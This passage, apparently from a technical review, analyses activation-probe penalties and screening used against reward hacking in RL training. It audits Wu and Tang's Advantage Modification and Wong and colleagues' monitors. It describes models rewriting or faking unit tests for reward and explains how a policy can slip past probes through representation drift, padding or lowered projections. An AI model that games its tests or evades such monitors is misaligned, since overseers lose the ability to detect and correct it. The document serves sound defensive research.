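Later rollouts don't share the exact noise of earlier ones, but they may share prompts. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in coding, medical and biography environments, and their coding runs made about six and a half passes through the training problems. If the prompt accounts for 30 percent of the variance in activations, a new rollout on an extraction prompt has 30 percent of the earlier rollout's inflation. In the example with 60 noise activations per group, this is a shift of about 1.5 standard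 deviations, up or down depending on the earlier rollout's label.

GRPO removes some of this, since subtracting the group's mean cancels any shift that affects every rollout equally. A threshold brings the problem back, because a moderate shift can push one honest rollout over it and leave another just below. A large shift pushes the whole group over, so every rollout receives the same penalty, the penalties cancel, and the hacks in that group go unpunished. Screening would discard all of the group's rollouts. Researchers can reduce the effect by taking equal numbers of hacking and honest rollouts from each extraction prompt, so that the prompt's contribution cancels when they subtract one set from the other. They still need to keep those prompts out of training to avoid it completely.

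### A division of 1,000 prompts

Four tasks need separate data. With 1,000 coding problems, a reasonable division would be:

| Prompts | Use | What the separation prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 200, extraction | Compute the direction | Any later test measuring the direction's fit to its own noise |
| 100, selection | Choose the layer, tokens, threshold and size of the penalty | Choosing the layer where noise inflates the score most |
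| 500, training | Sample the rollouts that the policy learns from | Rewards and penalties for accidents in the extraction data |
| 200, final test | Measure behaviour after training | Counting a lucky choice as a success |

Selecting a direction requires separate data because the best of several noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. A direction that does no better than guessing has a 2 percent chance of ranking at least 15 of 20 pairs correctly. If someone tries such directions from 36 layers and the results are independent, the chance that at least one scores 15 or more is 53 percent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real chance is lower, but a score of 15 still doesn't show that the chosen layer's direction is useful.

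This bias grows with the number of choices and shrinks with the amount of data used to choose between them. Wong and colleagues chose the layer for their coding probe by its AUROC on the test examples and reported that same AUROC, 0.983. They had only five layers to choose from and 1,577 test responses, so choosing this way probably raised the AUROC by less than 0.01, though it could have raised it a lot with only 20 examples.

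Splitting a dataset's rows at random doesn't keep the extraction and test data separate. If each prompt has eight rollouts and a random fifth of all rollouts go to the test, almost every test rollout will share its prompt with a rollout in the extraction data. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the general error of treating related measurements as independent. Lazic found it in 12 percent of the papers in one issue of a leading journal and suspected it in another 36 percent. Repeated rollouts add information about how the policy varies on one prompt, but eight rollouts on each of 200 prompts provide less information than 1,600 independent examples.

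Each prompt should therefore go into one set with all its rollouts, and near-duplicate problems should stay together. If a language model wrote the examples from templates, all the examples from a template should go into the same set, because otherwise a direction can pass the test by detecting the template's wording. The persona-vector recipe splits its 40 questions between extraction and testing, so no question appears in both. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further by computing directions from template-built pairs and evaluating them on 50 separate prompts, some of which change the topic or genre.

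The source of the rollouts also matters. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on rollouts from three unmonitored training runs, then used it as a penalty in re-runs with the same three random seeds and in runs with seven new seeds. The seed mainly determines the order of the training problems. Hacking stayed low in both sets of runs. To see whether the policy had changed its activations to lower the probe's score, they compared the probe's output on the trained model's activations with its output on the original model's. The average difference was 0.00 for the old seeds and −0.32 for the new ones. Testing only the old seeds would have suggested that the policy never learned to lower the score this way.

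The probe's training problems came from outside the standard training set but overlapped with two variants of it, the easy and medium sets. Wong and colleagues disclose the overlap, attribute it to a shortage of problems, and say the probe's results therefore apply to only one training set. In their appendix, they name the medium set, which is one of the overlapping two, so it is unclear whether the probe's training problems were separate from the ones it judged.

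### Labels can leak as well

Using separate prompts for the direction and the evaluation doesn't help if the same faulty judge labels both sets of answers. Suppose 20 percent of a policy's answers are sycophantic, and the judge flags those along with another 10 percent that are merely warm. A direction computed from its labels will partly represent warmth. Penalising that direction could remove the warm answers and leave the sycophantic ones, and the rate of sycophancy measured by the judge would fall from 30 to 20 percent.

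How serious this is depends on the labeller. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, one program labels both the probe's training data and the final results by running the code against the real tests, so it makes few mistakes for a direction to learn. In their medical environment, a language model, Qwen3-235B, decides whether an answer matches a physician's or supports the patient's mistaken guess. Its decisions determine both the reward and the reported rate of sycophancy, and in most of their experiments with judges, it also flags hacks for a penalty. People agreed with its comparisons on 96 percent of 50 answers, which suggests it is usually right, but training might still favour the few kinds of answer it misjudges.

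A second judge from the same model family as the first may not be enough, since the two could make the same mistakes. Human labels on a few hundred final answers, or a program that checks the behaviour directly, would be more independent.

### Refreshing a direction during training

A direction computed before training can go out of date. The policy may discover a new way to cheat, and if the reading model is the current policy, its activations can change too. The simplest remedy is to recompute the direction at intervals without touching the training prompts. With the division above, a refresh every 100 steps would work as follows:

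1. The current policy writes eight rollouts for each of the 200 extraction prompts and each of the 100 selection prompts.
2. A program, a judge or a person labels the 2,400 rollouts.
3. The researcher computes a new direction from the extraction rollouts and resets the threshold on the selection rollouts.
4. The new direction scores rollouts from the 500 training prompts for the next 100 steps.

None of the 2,400 rollouts enters an update. They add about 9 percent to the sampling at 256 rollouts per step, the number Wong and colleagues use.

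A refresh can fail because the penalty has made hacks rare. If only 1 percent of the 1,600 extraction rollouts are hacks, the new direction depends on just 16 examples of hacking. For groups of different sizes, the noise formula becomes √(D(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)), where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 3,072 independent dimensions, noise alone would separate these groups by almost 14 standard deviations, more than with 60 examples on each side. Keeping the old direction, or adding hacks from earlier in training, would be safer than using the new one.

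When prompts are scarce, cross-fitting avoids the need to set aside 200 of them for extraction. Every prompt contributes to a direction, but never to the one that scores it. The researcher combines the 200 extraction prompts with the 500 training prompts and divides the 700 into five folds of 140. Labelled rollouts from folds 2 to 5 produce a direction that scores fold 1, those from folds 1 and 3 to 5 produce one that scores fold 2, and so on. The selection and test prompts stay outside the folds. All rollouts in a GRPO group answer the same prompt, so they fall into one fold and the same direction scores them all. The five directions will differ somewhat in length and offset, so each needs its own threshold and should be rescaled on the selection prompts.

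The method comes from statistics. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) uses flexible machine learning models to help estimate quantities such as the effect of a treatment. It fits the model on one half of the data and estimates the effect on the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two estimates to recover the precision that a single split loses.

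They also constructed an example to show how little leakage can bias an estimate. Their fitted model was almost perfect, and its error shrank quickly as the data grew, but its prediction for each observation included a trace of that observation's own noise. When they used the same data for both steps, the final estimate was badly biased. Cross-fitting removed the bias and left the spread of the estimates about the same. A highly accurate direction could still have this problem if it scores the rollouts that produced it.

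The theory behind cross-fitting assumes independent observations, which reinforcement learning doesn't provide. The same policy generates the rollouts in every fold, and an update from one fold changes the policy for all the others. Cross-fitting still keeps a rollout's noise from directly entering its own score, but the folds aren't independent experiments, so the final test needs prompts that were in none of them.

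Cross-fitting also requires labels on training rollouts. If every rollout has an accurate label, it is probably better to use the labels for the penalty and skip the direction. A direction is useful when labels are expensive. For example, labelling two of the 16 rollouts for each of the 700 prompts would provide 1,400 labels, and the directions could score the other 9,800 rollouts.

### An audit of Wu and Tang's direction

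The shortcut direction that detected test-rewriting so well came from contrasting pairs of sentences about subjects other than coding. Wu and Tang (2026) wrote 80 pairs, using 60 to compute the direction and reserving 20 for validation, according to *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, the current version of their paper. They did the same for deception and for evaluation awareness, meaning awareness that someone or something will check the output.

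In this design, no coding rollout contributed to the direction, so no rollout's score could be inflated by its own noise. The 10-standard-deviation calculation at the start of this section therefore doesn't apply to the results on rollouts.

The validation is weak evidence. Wu and Tang projected both sentences of each of the 20 reserved pairs, and the one expressing the behaviour scored higher every time. If the true error rate were e, the chance of no errors in 20 independent pairs would be (1 − e)²⁰. This reaches 5 percent at e = 0.139, so a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of almost 14 percent at the usual one-sided 95 percent level. Ruling out an error rate above 1 percent would take 299 pairs without an error. Every layer they checked gave the same perfect result, but this adds little because the checks reuse the same 20 pairs.

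The comparison is also easier than the one training requires. The two sentences in a pair have similar wording and length, so most irrelevant differences cancel. Two rollouts in a GRPO group share a prompt but may differ in almost everything else.

#### How neutral are the pairs?

Wu and Tang avoided coding examples so that the direction would represent shortcuts in general and not programming vocabulary. The three shortcut pairs they print do avoid code, but all three are about gaming a measurement: a metric that rewards closing support tickets, an evaluator that looks for refusal keywords and a satisfaction survey. Gaming a measurement is much closer to rewriting a test than, for example, skipping a step in a recipe would be.

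Some of this is harmless, because both sentences in each pair mention the metric, evaluator or survey, and the subtraction should largely cancel those mentions. But in every printed pair the shortcut sentence continues with "so I can" and the honest one with "so I should", and only the shortcut sentences mention getting a high score. The direction may therefore partly represent the choice between "can" and "should", or mentions of scores. If the other 77 pairs follow the same pattern, testing on the reserved pairs can't reveal this, because the cues that helped form the direction would also help it pass.

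A better validation set would use different sentence patterns and include both honest sentences about high scores ("I can get a high score by solving the problem") and shortcuts that don't mention a score. If the direction also ranked these correctly, there would be much stronger evidence that it represents a general concept of shortcuts.

#### Detection on coding rollouts, and the controls

The evidence from rollouts is more relevant. Wu and Tang report it as AUC (AUROC on a scale of 0 to 100). If three hacks score 5, 4 and 2, and two honest rollouts score 3 and 1, the hack scores higher in five of the six pairs, for an AUC of 83. The shortcut direction's AUC of 97.0 means it ranked 97 percent of such pairs correctly. AUC measures only ranking, so it doesn't show where to set a threshold or how many honest rollouts a given threshold would flag.

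The control directions for verbosity, formality and code style did little better than chance. This is evidence against simple explanations such as length or tone, and against the possibility that any direction made from contrasting sentences would have detected the hacks. But these controls don't test the most plausible alternative, that the shortcut direction responds to text about scores and passing tests. A faked `run_tests()` that prints a success message contains that kind of text.

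Evaluation awareness is a more useful comparison, because its sentences also refer to being tested. Its scores rose moderately during hacking in Phi-4-mini and stayed mostly flat in Llama, so evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain the shortcut result by itself. A direction computed from honest and dishonest sentences that all mention high scores would test whether references to high scores explain it.

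Timing is another possible explanation. Successful hacks took over early in the run, but only after a phase of honest attempts. If the comparison pools rollouts from different steps, a direction that merely tracks the policy's progress could separate the two. The shortcut score stayed stable in runs where the model couldn't change the tests, which is evidence against this explanation. Computing the AUC within each training step or each GRPO group would show whether timing is responsible. The within-group AUC would also measure the kind of ranking the algorithm uses.

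#### Choices made on the coding data

Wu and Tang chose the shortcut direction over deception and evaluation awareness because it tracked hacking best on labelled coding rollouts. They calculated the direction from sentence pairs outside coding, as they claim, but used coding data to choose it. Picking one of three directions on thousands of rollouts adds very little statistical bias. However, someone without labelled hacks wouldn't have known which of the three to use.

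They also chose the strength of their penalty by comparing results on Phi-4-mini, and they report the winning setting's results again among the main findings. For their best-performing version of the penalty, the hack rate levelled off above the chosen strength, so luck probably played a small part. The other models provide a cleaner test because they were trained with the same strength, without separate tuning.

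### What separate data cannot fix

Separate data prevents a direction from being tested on the same noise it was extracted from. It doesn't help when the extraction and test data share a misleading pattern. For example, one of the formality pairs in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* contrasts a professional email with a text message to a friend. A direction extracted from such pairs might represent the audience or the medium instead of formality, and it would still separate new emails from new text messages. Only examples that break the pattern, such as a formal text message, can reveal the problem.

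*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trained probes to distinguish positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a BERT language model with random weights. The probes did better than chance even under cross-validation, which tests each example with a probe trained on others. A random network has learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still depend on the words in the review, and the probes probably detected those words. The paper recommends repeating the same analysis on a randomised network for comparison. If a shortcut direction worked equally well in the randomised network, the model's learned representations would add nothing, and a simple word count might work as well.

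A threshold can also fail when the domain changes. Wong and colleagues trained a coding probe on general examples of deception and set its threshold on validation data from the same sources, aiming to flag 10 percent of honest responses. It flagged 39.7 percent of honest coding responses. The validation data was separate from the training data but came from the wrong domain. A few hundred labelled rollouts from the actual environment would have exposed the error before reinforcement learning began. Even in-domain data has limits once reinforcement learning starts. Their biography probe caught 68 percent of hallucinated responses beforehand but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during it.

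That last drop involves the policy, which changes after every update. To check for change, Wu and Tang extracted the shortcut direction again from models that had finished reinforcement learning, and found a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. But they used the same sentences each time. If training barely alters how a model processes those sentences, even a direction that captured only noise would come out almost the same. The models had also trained without a penalty on the direction, so training didn't reward them for changing how they represented shortcuts. A stronger check would measure whether the direction still separates hacks from honest work in labelled rollouts from the policy while it trains under the penalty.

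## Turning projections into a penalty on the reward

A direction gives one projection for each token at each layer, but GRPO takes only one reward per rollout. To use projections as a penalty, researchers have to combine them into a single score and decide which model's activations to read and how high a score must be before it lowers the rollout's reward. These choices partly determine how the policy can avoid the penalty.

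### Which tokens and layers to read

Only the response tokens can distinguish rollouts within a GRPO group. A language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so rollouts for the same prompt have identical activations throughout the prompt. Averaging activations over the prompt and response together shrinks the differences between rollouts, and using only the prompt tokens removes them.

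Token projections are usually averaged over the response, as with persona vectors. Suppose a rollout contains 100 tokens that rewrite tests, each with a projection of 20, and 400 ordinary tokens with a projection of 0, so the mean is 4. If the policy adds 500 tokens of harmless comments that also have a projection of 0, the mean falls to 2 although the hack is the same. A penalty on the mean could therefore train the policy to pad its answers.

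Padding doesn't lower the maximum, but a longer answer has more chances of a stray high value. For independent, normally distributed noise, the expected maximum is about 3.0 standard deviations above the mean in 500 tokens and 3.4 in 2,000. A penalty on the maximum would therefore discourage long answers to some extent. Averaging the highest 5 percent of projections is a compromise, and gives 20 for both versions of the rollout above. Wong and colleagues instead used an attention probe, which learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each token.

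Reading only the last token of the response is simplest. The model has processed the whole answer by then, but that token's activation may mostly represent what comes next, such as the end of the text. The results of Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that this method may also suit some models better than others.

Averaging over several layers makes the score less dependent on the choice of layer. With a single direction, averaging the activations before projecting gives the same score as averaging the projections, because the dot product is linear. If each layer has its own direction, it is better to divide each layer's projections by their typical spread before averaging, because activations tend to have larger norms in later layers and the last layers would otherwise dominate.

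### The current policy or a frozen copy

The reading model, whose activations supply the projections, can be either a frozen copy of the policy or the current policy. A frozen copy's weights never change, so a rollout's score can change only if its text changes. The current policy can score the same text differently later in training. Suppose a faked test projects at 8 before training. After 200 steps, the identical text still projects at 8 in the frozen copy but at 5 in the current policy. The policy still fakes tests, but its weights have changed so that faking them produces a lower score. Wong and colleagues call such a change representation drift.

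GRPO doesn't reward this drift directly. It treats the reward as a constant, so no gradient passes through the score to the activations. All rollouts in a group come from the same weights, so their scores can differ only because their texts differ. But every update that makes some text more likely also changes the activations, which can lower the projection. Wong and colleagues found that an ordinary reward penalty was enough to cause such drift.

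A frozen copy rules this out but gives up one of the two possible advantages of activations over a judge. Its score depends only on the text, as a judge's verdict does, so it can't detect evidence of cheating that appears in the policy's activations but not in the text. The policy may also start to write in ways the frozen copy never would, which makes the extraction data less representative. A cautious design would use the frozen copy's score for the penalty, but also compute the current policy's score and treat a growing gap between the two as a warning.

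Compute needn't decide the matter. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a benchmark of defences against test-overwriting, used a separate GPU worker to collect activations in the runs that needed them. Those runs took about 3.5 hours on five H200 GPUs, compared with 3 hours on four for the others, which is nearly 50% more GPU-hours. According to its appendix, reading the activations during generation could be much faster. Reading them from a frozen copy normally requires another pass over the text, but many GRPO systems already run a reference copy over each rollout to penalise drift from it, and they could read the activations in the same pass.

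### Normalising within the group or against a fixed baseline

A projection of 8 means little without something to compare it with. Normalising within the group compares it with the other answers to the same prompt:

z = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Using z-scores cancels the prompt's effect on the projections. If a problem that mentions testing raises every projection by 4, the z-scores don't change. They also adjust if training shifts all projections up or down.

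However, every group has at least one rollout above its average unless all the scores are equal. If 16 honest rollouts project between 2 and 3, those closest to 3 will have a positive z even though none of them is a hack. If 16 hacks project between 7 and 9, those below the mean will have a negative z and won't be penalized.

The alternative is a fixed baseline, such as the mean and standard deviation of held-out honest rollouts. If these are 3 and 1, a hack at 8 has a z of 5 in any group. The honest rollouts above would all have a z of zero or less, so a one-sided penalty would not affect them. But the baseline can go out of date, and a baseline computed from the wrong kind of data can flag far too many honest answers, as happened with Wong and colleagues' coding probe. Equal penalties also still cancel if every rollout in a group hacks.

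### Advantage Modification

Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, normalises within the group. They tested it mainly on Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which predate the routine use of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks, so any hacking should come from Wu and Tang's own training. Each run lasted 200 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt.

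Without a penalty, both models went through the three phases of failed hacking, honest attempts and successful hacking with all five random seeds. In one early rollout, Phi-4-mini's rewritten test asserted that "abc" and "abdc" are not one edit apart. The assertion was wrong, because inserting a "d" turns "abc" into "abdc", and the run failed at that line.

The return to hacking depended on how much reward honest work could earn. When Wu and Tang switched from medium and hard problems to easy and medium ones, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never entered the third phase. Llama, which solved fewer, still entered it. This affects how large a penalty has to be. On hard problems, the usual alternative to a successful hack is an honest failure worth 0.5, so a penalty that cuts the hack's reward from 3.5 to 1 may still leave hacking better rewarded.

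#### The formulas

For each rollout i, Wu and Tang project an activation averaged over layers 60 to 75 percent of the way through the model onto the shortcut direction. This gives a score s_i, which they normalise:

z_i = (s_i − group mean) / max(group standard deviation, 0.1)

The 0.1 prevents tiny differences from producing large z-scores when all the scores are nearly equal. They tried two penalties, both of which apply only when z is above 0:

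- additive: r′ = r − α·max(z, 0)
- multiplicative: r′ = r·(1 − α·sigmoid(z)) for z above 0, and r′ = r otherwise

The number α sets the strength of the penalty, and the main experiments use α = 2. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1 as z increases. GRPO then computes the advantages from the new rewards r′ as usual.

For example, a group might contain one hack, one honest pass and two honest failures, with projections of 8, 3, 2 and 3. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.35, so the hack's z is (8 − 4)/2.35, or about 1.71. The other three are below the mean and keep their rewards.

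| Rollout | z | Original reward | Additive reward | Multiplicative reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | 1.71 | 3.5 | 0.09 | −2.42 |
| Honest pass | −0.43 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Honest failure | −0.85 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Honest failure | −0.43 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The additive penalty is 2 × 1.71, or about 3.41. For the multiplicative one, sigmoid(1.71) is about 0.85, so the factor is 1 − 2 × 0.85, or about −0.69 before rounding. The new advantages are:

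| Rollout | Original advantage | Additive | Multiplicative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack | +1 | −0.77 | −1.41 |
| Honest pass | +1 | +1.72 | +1.42 |
| Honest failures | −1 | −0.47 | −0.01 |

With either penalty, the update discourages hacking instead of encouraging it, and reinforces the honest pass more than before. The multiplicative penalty also almost stops the update from discouraging the honest failures, because the hack's large negative reward lowers the group mean close to the reward those failures receive.

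#### Why the penalty comes before normalisation

Wu and Tang change the rewards before GRPO converts them into advantages, so the group's mean and standard deviation reflect the penalty. If they had subtracted the additive penalty from the advantages instead, the hack's advantage would have been −2.41 and the other three would have stayed at +1, −1 and −1, so penalizing the hack would not have raised the honest pass's advantage.

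The order matters even more for the multiplicative version, because rewards here are never negative but advantages often are. A failed hack might have an advantage of −1 and a factor of −0.69. Multiplying the two gives +0.69, so the update would encourage failed hacks.

The penalty is one-sided for a related reason. If low projections increased the reward, the policy could earn more reward by lowering its projection without doing anything useful. Wu and Tang want to avoid this second-order hacking, but a one-sided penalty only partly prevents it. When some rollouts lose reward, the group mean falls and the others' advantages rise. In a group of 16 successful hacks, plain GRPO gives every rollout an advantage of 0. With the penalty, hacks with below-average projections get positive advantages, so the update reinforces the hacks that look least like shortcuts.

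### Why α = 2 might work where α = 1 fails

With the multiplicative penalty, raising α from 1 to 2 reduced Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 84.0 to 24.9 percent, and larger values changed it little further. Wu and Tang report this without deriving it from the formula, but simple arithmetic predicts an abrupt drop like this.

The hack's z depends on how many other rollouts hack. Take a group of 16 that contains only successful hacks, all with the same high projection, and honest failures, all with the same low one. If a fraction p of the rollouts hack, each hack's z is √((1 − p)/p), whatever the two projections are. The more common hacking is, the smaller the penalty on each hack. This is what one hack would earn, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure:

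| Hacks among 16 | z of each hack | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −4.25 | 0.07 | −3.36 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 0.04 | 0.53 | −2.45 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 2.35 | 1.26 | −0.98 |
| 15 | 0.26 | 2.98 | 1.53 | −0.45 |

With the multiplicative penalty at α = 1, a hack still earns more than an honest failure once four of the 16 rollouts hack. With the additive penalty at α = 2, it does so once five hack. With the multiplicative penalty at α = 2, a hack never earns more, because every factor is below zero. The threshold for the multiplicative penalty is α = 12/7, or about 1.71, where a hack just above the mean earns 3.5 × (1 − 0.857) = 0.5, the same as an honest failure.

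When a group contains only two different rewards, normalisation cancels the size of the gap between them, so the advantages depend only on which reward is higher and how many rollouts earn it. In the group with 12 hacks, plain GRPO gives each hack an advantage of +0.58 and each honest failure −1.73. The multiplicative penalty at α = 1 brings the rewards closer together but leaves these advantages unchanged, so it has no effect. At α = 2 the signs of the advantages reverse, and a larger α changes nothing further, which matches the sharp fall and the plateau.

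Real groups also include honest passes, and their projections vary. In a group with many hacks, some hacks will fall below the mean projection and keep the full reward of 3.5, which may be one reason that a quarter of Phi-4-mini's answers were still hacks at α = 2. The arithmetic is also consistent with the additive penalty's weaker result at α = 2, a hack rate of 64.8 percent. From the first training step, Wu and Tang saw many attempts to rewrite the tests, so a group could contain enough high projections to shield a successful hack before hacking became dominant.

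Their explanation is that the multiplicative penalty concentrates on high-reward rollouts, which drive the collapse into hacking, while the additive penalty also lowers the reward for honest failures. This is correct but incomplete, because an honest pass earns the same 3.5 as a hack, so the size of the reward alone can't distinguish them.

### What happens to honest work

At α = 2, the multiplicative penalty turns a positive reward negative for every rollout whose projection is above the mean. Just above the mean, the reward falls to about zero, because sigmoid(0) is 0.5 and 1 − 2 × 0.5 is 0. Rollouts just below the mean keep their full reward.

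Suppose all four rollouts in a group are honest, with rewards of 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5 and projections of 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0. The standard deviation is 0.07, so the floor of 0.1 applies and the first rollout's z is 1. Its reward falls from 3.5 to −1.62 and its advantage from +1 to −1.28, because its projection is 0.1 above the mean. The floor gives little protection here, because the multiplicative penalty would take away the whole reward even if the floor shrank z almost to 0. An additive penalty would take away almost nothing in that case.

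The multiplicative penalty barely changed test performance when there was no hacking to suppress, though a penalty this indiscriminate ought to hurt training. When Wu and Tang trained with the loophole closed, Phi-4-mini solved 15.0 percent of the LeetCode test problems with the penalty and 15.2 percent without it, and Llama solved 6.8 percent either way.

One possible explanation is that honest passes still earn more than honest failures on average. If projections are normally distributed and unrelated to correctness, half of the passes keep 3.5 and the other half fall to about −1.2 on average, so passes average 1.1 overall. Honest failures average about 0.2. The gap shrinks from 3 to about 1, which would make the update noisier, but it still favours solving the problem. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also restores some of the signal's strength. Another possibility is that honest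 passes have lower shortcut projections than honest failures, in which case the penalty would help to separate them. Wu and Tang don't report the share of honest passes that were penalised, which would show which explanation is right.

The additive penalty casts some doubt on the first explanation. If projections are unrelated to correctness, this penalty subtracts the same amount on average from passes and failures and keeps the gap of 3, so it should do less damage. Yet Phi-4-mini solved only 12.7 percent with this penalty. Wu and Tang attribute all the differences in this experiment to sampling variance in the test set. But if a drop from 15.2 to 12.7 is noise, the closeness of 15.2 and 15.0 can't rule out a moderate loss.

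The penalty also affects groups where every rollout is an honest failure worth 0.5, which must be common for models that solve so few problems. Plain GRPO gives no training signal for such a group because all the advantages are 0. With either penalty, the rollouts with above-average projections get lower rewards than the others, and normalisation scales these differences up to the usual size. The update then only pushes the policy towards lower shortcut projections. This may be harmless, but it could make up a large part of the training signal.

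### Results against other defences

Wu and Tang compared Advantage Modification with two other defences. The first, suppression during generation, removes the positive part of each activation along the shortcut direction while the policy writes its rollouts. The second is a reward penalty based on the verdict of a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which they prompted only to assess whether the rollout seemed to exploit the evaluator. They measured hacking when the policy could rewrite the test function, and problem-solving when it could not. All figures are percentages on the LeetCode test set.

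| Training | Phi-4-mini hacks | Phi-4-mini solves | Llama-3.2-3B hacks | Llama-3.2-3B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Suppression during generation | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Additive penalty | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Judge penalty | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| Loophole closed, no intervention | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

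Among the runs with the loophole open, the multiplicative penalty did best in every column. It recovered 77 percent of the problem-solving that Phi-4-mini lost to the loophole and 65 percent of what Llama lost. The judge recovered 49 percent in both models. The penalty also limited the damage on other coding tests. On HumanEval, Phi-4-mini scored 65.2 percent with the penalty, 57.3 without it and 68.2 with the loophole closed. But both models still hacked about eight to ten times as often with the penalty as they did when trained with the loophole closed.

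The judge does almost as well as the multiplicative penalty, with hack rates 6.7 and 8.5 percentage points higher. Wu and Tang give no confidence intervals, but a rate of 99.9 percent implies several hundred test answers, so the sampling error is probably modest. Variation between training runs is a bigger worry. In most of the runs in *Steering RL Training*, hacking was either suppressed completely or rose to between 40 and 60 percent. If Wu and Tang's runs behaved similarly, one more run with that much hacking could account for the whole difference between the judge and the penalty.

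The choice of formula mattered far more than the choice between activations and a judge. Both versions of Advantage Modification use the same projections, yet their hack rates differ by about 40 points in Phi-4-mini and 33 in Llama, and the judge does much better than the additive version. Wu and Tang don't give the size or form of the judge's penalty. If it subtracted a fixed amount that left some hacks worth more than an honest failure, a larger deduction might have closed the judge's gap with the better version. A stronger judge might also have closed it. *Steering RL Training* also used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge, without reasoning, and the judge's accuracy at identifying hacks fell to about 50 percent during training.

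Wu and Tang say the judge penalty did worse because it intervenes only at inference time, but they also list it among the training-time interventions. Their explanation could apply to suppression during generation, which doesn't change the reward. The result therefore doesn't establish that activations provide information the judge lacked, especially since these hacks are visible in the code.

Qwen3 models, which had already gone through reinforcement learning before Wu and Tang trained them, gave similar results:

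| Training | Qwen3-4B hacks | Qwen3-4B solves | Qwen3-8B hacks | Qwen3-8B solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 79.0 | 11.5 | 75.2 | 14.0 |
| Additive penalty | 47.9 | 13.2 | 44.0 | 16.2 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 18.1 | 20.1 | 16.0 | 24.5 |

This is good evidence that the difference between the two formulas isn't specific to the first two models. Wu and Tang didn't run the judge or suppression during generation on Qwen3, so the Qwen3 results don't help compare activations with other defences.

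### Which token did Wu and Tang read?

Wu and Tang write that they take the score from the last token of the prompt, which can't work if taken literally. All rollouts in a group share a prompt, so they would all have the same activation at that token and the same score. Each z would be 0 divided by 0.1, which is 0, and neither penalty would apply. Advantage Modification would then be ordinary GRPO and could not have lowered the hack rate from 99.9 to 24.9 percent.

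This reading has problems even if normalisation is over the whole batch of 256 rollouts. All rollouts from one prompt would still receive the same additive penalty, which disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The multiplicative penalty at α = 2 would multiply all the rewards in some groups by a negative number, so failed rollouts would score higher than successful ones. Training with the loophole closed didn't go badly, as it probably would have if rewards had been reversed in this way.

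The most likely explanation is a slip in the text. When Wu and Tang analyse hacking during training, they say that they project each rollout's activations. They extracted the direction from the last token of each sentence, so the last token of the response would be the natural counterpart, though the mean over the response would also produce differences within a group. The paper links to no code that would show which they used.

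The shortcut direction's AUC of 97.0 doesn't settle the question either, because it may partly reflect how far training had progressed, which a score computed from the prompt could also reflect. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* reports that swapping prompt activations between models can transfer or reduce hacking, so these activations probably change as a policy learns to hack.

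Wu and Tang write the additive formula with an index for each token and then sum the rewards over tokens. If they had subtracted the penalty at every token, a 300-token rollout would have lost 300 times the intended amount. Such a large penalty doesn't fit the additive version's weak results, so they probably subtracted it once per rollout.

Anyone reusing the method needs to know which response tokens to read. In the hacks that Wu and Tang print, the rewritten test function comes at or near the end of the answer. A score from the last token would be taken close to the hack in these examples, but it might miss one that came hundreds of tokens earlier.

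## Choosing between penalising and discarding flagged rollouts

A penalty keeps a flagged rollout in the update but lowers its reward, while screening removes the rollout from the update. The detector's mistakes affect the two methods differently, and screening can let hacking return even when the detector makes no mistakes.

In this section, a monitor is whatever flags the rollouts, whether a probe, a judge or a program with access to the ground truth. Its recall is the share of hacks it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of honest rollouts it flags.

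### How screening acts on a group

Wong and colleagues screen for flagged rollouts after the rollouts are rewarded but before GRPO computes the advantages. They exclude flagged rollouts from the group's mean and standard deviation and set those rollouts' contribution to the policy gradient to zero. Only the separate term that limits drift from the reference model still applies to them.

In this example, a group contains an honest pass and a hack, which each earn a reward of 3.5, and two honest failures, A and B, which each earn 0.5. The penalty subtracts 3, the whole reward for passing the tests, from each flagged rollout. The table shows the resulting advantages, with a dash for each rollout that screening removes.

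| Flagged | Method | Honest pass | Hack | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Hack | Screening | +1.41 | – | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Hack | Penalty | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Honest pass | Screening | – | +1.41 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| Honest pass | Penalty | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Hack and failure A | Screening | +1 | – | – | −1 |
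| Hack and failure A | Penalty | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 | 0 |

If the monitor flags only the hack, penalising and discarding both stop the update from reinforcing it, but only penalising trains the model against it. The effect is modest because a penalty of 3 gives the hack the same reward as an honest failure. In a group with no honest pass, the flagged hacks and the failures would all earn 0.5 and have advantages of 0, so penalising the hacks would do no more than discarding them.

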